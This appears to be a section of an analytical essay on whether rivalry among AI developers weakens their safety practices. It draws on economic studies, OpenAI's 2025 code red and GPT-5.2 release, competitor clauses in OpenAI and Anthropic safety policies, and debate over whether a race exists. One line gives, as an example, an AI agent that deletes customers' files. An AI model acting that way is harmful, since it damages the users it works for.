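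Even with perfect records, a study of AI developers would have few cases. If five developers each released five systems a year for three years, there would be 75 releases. If testing times typically varied by about four weeks around their average, and half of the releases followed a rival's launch, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about two and a half weeks. Bennett and colleagues could find an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests. A study of AI developers could easily miss an effect that mattered, so a null result would be weak evidence that rivalry was harmless.

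### How far the results carry over

The drug study is a reason not to assume that AI developers react to every move a rival makes, but its result may depend on features of drug research that AI lacks. Drug companies seldom start or stop programmes, whereas an AI developer can presumably move staff and computing power to an urgent launch much faster. The number of prizes also matters. If several AI companies can prosper with similar products, their position resembles that of the makers of ACE inhibitors, of which there were at least 12. A contest to build one decisive system would be much closer to the winner-takes-all model, and the drug data provide little evidence about it.

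Lerner's result could apply to the pace of AI research if users switch quickly to the best system, as disk drive buyers did. It gives us a reason to check whether developers just behind the leader hurry the most. Whether they would also be less careful depends on how much time they could save by skipping safety work, which we can't learn from the disk drive industry.

Of these studies, the one on emissions tests comes closest to a yes on all four questions, at least for the claim that competition lowers standards. However, the garages were not in a race. They gained nothing from being first, and their incentive to be lenient came from customers who wanted to pass. A lenient test benefits the driver, while the pollution harms everyone who breathes the air. Similarly, some AI safety measures inconvenience the customer and mostly protect other people, such as refusing to answer a dangerous question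 or taking an extra month for testing. The New York result is a good reason to expect competition to weaken such measures, but a much weaker reason to expect developers to neglect faults that customers would notice, such as an AI agent that deletes their files.

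## What AI developers have been recorded doing

Bennett and colleagues could study competition among garages because New York State keeps data on every emissions test. Nobody keeps comparable data on AI developers, so evidence of how rivalry affects them has to come from company policies, executives' statements and press reports. These sources are sometimes very informative about a single decision.

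### Answering a rival's launch

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew comparisons with the best American systems and cost much less. About a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X, welcomed the new competitor and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that he then said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its existing research plans.

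The post is good evidence that a rival's launch can affect OpenAI's schedule, but weak evidence about safety. Altman didn't name the releases, and a company can release a finished system sooner without testing it less.

OpenAI reacted more strongly to Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff to direct more resources to ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) quotes the memo as saying "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", and notes that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman asked staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. He also told teams to pause work on a video app and to pause the company's pursuit of AGI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Keegan's *OpenAI races to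 release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

Most race models give each developer a single speed, but OpenAI seems to have sped up ChatGPT by slowing down other products. If the Journal's report is right, competition over the chatbot slowed OpenAI's work on AGI, which is the prize in many of the models. Investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether rivalry speeds OpenAI up, depending on whether they measured only ChatGPT or only its long-term research.

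None of these reports mentions OpenAI moving people or computing power away from safety work. The code red therefore shows that a developer reacted to a rival, which is one of the causes in a race model, but not that it became less careful.

### Rivals in the safety rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. These policies are better evidence about care than the memo, because they describe when a company would change its precautions.

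OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it can "rigorously confirm" such a release. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and the remaining safeguards must be "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

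The reasoning here differs from a race model's, despite the resemblance. Suppose ten people a year would use OpenAI's system to plan an attack, and its safeguards stop nine of them. If a rival releases an equally capable system with no safeguards, and all nine switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards no longer prevent anything. This holds even if OpenAI has nothing to gain from being ahead. A developer could invoke the clause because its precautions had become useless, because they were driving customers away, or both, and only the loss of customers is a competitive motive.

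The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Two developers that both follow the rule can't lower each other's standards step by step, because neither may drop below the less careful of the two. But a third developer that follows no such rule could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

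An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly concern "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get there, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
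- Its competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction. It will delay for as long as that takes.
- A competitor has found a better precaution. If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

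Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead closely resembles the pacing profile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that profile, a leader that has gone far enough beyond the safety threshold pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Anthropic likewise promises to wait until it can argue that its AI model is safe or until it has lost its lead. A real company has therefore described its future choices in nearly the same terms as the paper, but this does not test the formal model, because the policy came out seven months before the paper and Fudenberg and Koh could have known about it.

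Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is some evidence about which game it thinks it is in. A developer that would really slow down if it were sure its rivals were being careful must be in something more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also gladly make the promise, because it might persuade others to slow down. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic kept the promise when doing so required a large sacrifice.

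Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The appendix sets a minimum, requiring Anthropic to delay when it is ahead and also when competitors are careful. In a note on a minor update in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

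The new policy also has a possible explanation besides rivalry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another of Anthropic's justifications. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A company with no rivals could have the same incentive. The timing fits this explanation too, since the old promises may have been easier to keep while the thresholds were far away. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic judged that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

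Making commitments depend on what rivals do wasn't entirely new, either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Someone who compared only the headline promises would overestimate how much Anthropic's position had changed.

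### Tracing one decision

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. An investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. Some evidence has to exist if an explanation is true, so the explanation fails if that evidence is missing. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Other evidence would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Finding this kind of evidence, often called a smoking gun, strongly supports the explanation, but its absence proves little.

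In both cases, what matters is how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another. For explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after the code red memo, is a good case to try. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI hurried the release because of Gemini 3. At least three others are plausible:

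| Explanation for the date | What we would expect to find | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hurried because of Gemini 3 | An earlier plan with a later date | Unnamed sources described one, but executives denied that Gemini 3 was the reason |
| The model was ready | A finished model before the memo, and a date set before Gemini 3 | Testers had the model for several weeks, but no dated plan is public |
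| OpenAI needed revenue | Priority for whatever would bring in money soonest | ChatGPT got priority, but OpenAI delayed advertising |
| OpenAI wanted to win business customers back from Anthropic | A launch aimed at coding and office work | The launch stressed both |

OpenAI executives told reporters that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). This means that OpenAI had finished the model before the memo. The claim is fairly credible because the testers included named companies, such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom, that could have contradicted it. It rules out the possibility that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, though OpenAI may still have moved the finished model's release date.

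Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason OpenAI chose that week. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports executives saying that GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3, since OpenAI works on several releases at once.

These denials should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that Gemini 3 set the launch date. If executives would deny being hurried 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 95 per cent of the time when it was false, their denials would lower a 50 per cent estimate to 46 per cent. A launch calendar from early November would be far more informative. It might have an 80 per cent chance of showing 11 December if Gemini 3 played no part, but only a 5 per cent chance if OpenAI later moved the date. On those assumptions, finding 11 December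 on the calendar would lower the estimate from 50 to 6 per cent.

On the other side, according to a press report from the week before the launch, based on unnamed sources, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward under competitive pressure. The report gave 9 December as the new date. This was only two days off, which suggests that the sources knew something about OpenAI's plans, though they may not have known the reason for the change. If they were right, OpenAI moved the launch forward by at most 20 days.

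The evidence that OpenAI hurried because of money is mixed. Keegan suggests that Altman feared a weaker ChatGPT would not bring in enough cash to pay for OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of deals. But OpenAI delayed its advertising plans, which a company that needed cash immediately would probably not have done, though one worried about its income over several years might well have put keeping its users first. This motive is also hard to separate from rivalry, because Google was one reason OpenAI might lose users. A fall in ChatGPT's traffic for some other reason would have distinguished the two explanations, because OpenAI would then have hurried only if it was worried about money.

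Anthropic may have mattered as much to OpenAI as Google did. Kahn reports that Anthropic had by some measures overtaken OpenAI in sales of coding tools to businesses, and OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as especially good at coding and professional work. A two-player model of OpenAI and Google could therefore correctly predict that OpenAI would hurry but be wrong about which rival it was responding to.

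OpenAI most likely had a nearly finished model and released it days or weeks early because competition made an early release more attractive. Even if so, this doesn't establish that OpenAI took less care. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release so they could improve the model, but there is no indication that they wanted more safety testing. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was better on nearly every measure of safety and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. To check whether OpenAI took less care, an investigator would need to know how long it tested GPT-5.2 and how long it had planned to test the model before it learned of Gemini 3's release.

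### Calls to slow down

Developers have also argued for restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon said they supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

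Public support for joint restraint is consistent with race models. In nearly all of these models, developers would rather that everyone slowed down than that everyone raced, so each would gladly sign a letter asking for a binding rule. We should expect this support in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game, and in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing are equilibria, so it is little evidence of which of these games developers are in.

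A developer slowing down alone would be more surprising, because doing so never benefits a player in a prisoner's dilemma. It would also help to know what terms a developer would accept. Critics mentioned in the same paper warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. A leader that supports pacing might want to give safety research time to catch up, or to keep its lead. It could show that safety was its main reason by supporting a rule that let competitors catch up.

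According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia committed to four layers of safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has no penalties and does not address the speed of AI development. A developer that intended to keep racing would therefore give up little by signing it.

The audits could still help if they led developers to spend more on safety. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent if they continue to race. With a coordinated pace, it would be 4.1 per cent. These figures depend on the same assumed risks as the rest of his exercise, but they illustrate how an agreement on precautions differs from one on speed.

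A pause in training or a shelved release is better evidence of restraint than a signature, because the developer gives something up. Even so, it would contradict only the few race models in which developers race in all circumstances. In Armstrong's model, the leader takes more care when it is far ahead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pause when they are slightly above the safety threshold.

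The pause may also have had nothing to do with rivals. A developer might stop work to fix a security hole in its own systems even if it had no competitors. It might hold back a product because it feared lawsuits, or because another accident would drive customers away. A company with these motives can make the same announcement as one that is pacing, since a company protecting itself will usually call its actions responsible.

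How a pause ends probably reveals more about the developer's motive than how it begins. A developer that is pacing should resume when safety catches up or when a rival stops holding back. One that is making a repair should resume when the repair is finished, whatever its rivals are doing. A developer that fears liability should hold back harmless internal systems for less time than systems that could harm customers or strangers. One worried mainly about its reputation might resume once public attention has moved on. An investigator would need to know the conditions managers set for resuming, preferably from a document written at the time.

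### Is there anything to win?

Most race models assume that being first brings a large and lasting reward. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors, argues that it doesn't. The paper mainly disputes the American government's idea of a race with China, but much of the argument also applies to companies.

They point out that the space race ended when someone landed on the Moon, whereas AI development has no equivalent moment. A country that gained a military lead could make it permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by threatening to destroy it. They consider this a war of domination, which few people mean when they talk about winning a race.

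Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads don't last, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Sometimes competitors learn the most important fact, that an approach works, from a launch that reveals no methods. They learned this about reasoning models when OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

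On profits, Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it, so customers can switch easily. They say that companies change places on the leaderboards every month, but acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether any company will gain a lasting advantage.

In December 2025, it wasn't obvious which AI developer was the leader. Google's Gemini 3 was ahead in most categories of LMArena, a public leaderboard, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead in coding. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving each developer a single capability score in a model requires assuming that the question of who leads has an answer.

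The o1 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arbel and Tokson chose it to illustrate fast copying. A fair estimate would require listing every major advance and recording how long rivals took to match each one. The list would have to include advances that nobody has matched yet, since omitting them would make leads look shorter than they are. Changes at the top of a leaderboard are informative only if the gaps are large enough to matter to customers or governments.

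Racing can be harmful even if leads are short. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by its enmity. Leaky knowledge makes losing less bad, which lowers $e$, but it also keeps rivals close behind, which lowers $\Delta$. If leaks halve both the lead, from 0.5 to 0.25, and enmity, from 1 to 0.5, the safety level stays at 0.5. Leaks make the leader more careful only if they reduce enmity proportionally more than they reduce the lead.

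A government that thinks there is a finish line may hurry towards it whether or not it exists. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. They also worry that talk of a race could create one, because each country would see the other's investment as a threat. This seems right, but it means that a race model might correctly explain behaviour even if there were no finish line. Their argument is a stronger objection to racing than to the claim that people are racing.

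The main reply is that a future lead could differ from past ones, because a small head start might grow into a huge advantage if AI systems could improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would require exponential growth, while technologies usually run into diminishing returns. They expect hardware and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and suggest that America's competitors may have an advantage there.

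Exponential growth alone doesn't determine whether a lead is decisive. If two developers improve at the same exponential rate and one started four months earlier, it stays four months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as capable as its rival, which probably isn't decisive, but if it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 400 times as capable. Whether four months is enough to win therefore depends on how much a developer can do in that time, and we can't infer from the history of AI so far how fast a self-improving system would advance.

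Some leads in other technologies have also lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that etch the most advanced chips, both of which depend on industrial capacity and on skills that are hard to write down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and people changing jobs. But if electricity and hardware become the bottlenecks, as they predict, AI could resemble those industries more closely, and the country with more electricity and hardware could keep its lead.

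### Reading a selective record

OpenAI publicized its response to DeepSeek and later denied reacting to another rival, and it had reasons for both statements. In January 2025, Altman had reason to reassure users and investors that OpenAI would respond to DeepSeek. In December, the company had reason to seem unhurried, because on the day it released GPT-5.2 a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide, and it already faced several others over suicides. Neither statement is therefore reliable evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking, and an admission that hurt the company would be more convincing.

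Leaks are selective in a different way. Suppose a company reacts strongly to 2 of its rivals' 20 launches. Reporters will probably hear about those two but not the other 18, because people rarely leak instructions to carry on as normal. Someone who relied on press reports could easily conclude that the company reacts to every launch.

No public data series on safety effort would correct for this. Anthropic's new policy might eventually help, because the company has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high, and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risks other developers already pose, it must explain how comparisons with competitors affected its assessment. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This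 could provide a dated record of what managers believed about their rivals, which the statistical tests in the previous section would need. But Anthropic can redact parts of the published version, and the policy does not require it to disclose how long it had planned to test a model.

A historian can establish without a race model that Altman's memo moved resources to ChatGPT and that Anthropic has tied some of its promises to its lead, but a model is useful for working out how such rules would interact. If two developers with highly capable models both adopted Anthropic's appendix, one that was clearly ahead would wait, and the other might catch up. Once they were level, neither would have a lead that required it to delay. Each would have to match the other's precautions only if it had strong evidence that the other could make a convincing case that its models were safe. If both had that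 evidence, they could keep each other careful. If neither did, the appendix would allow both to go ahead, even though each had promised to be careful if the other was.
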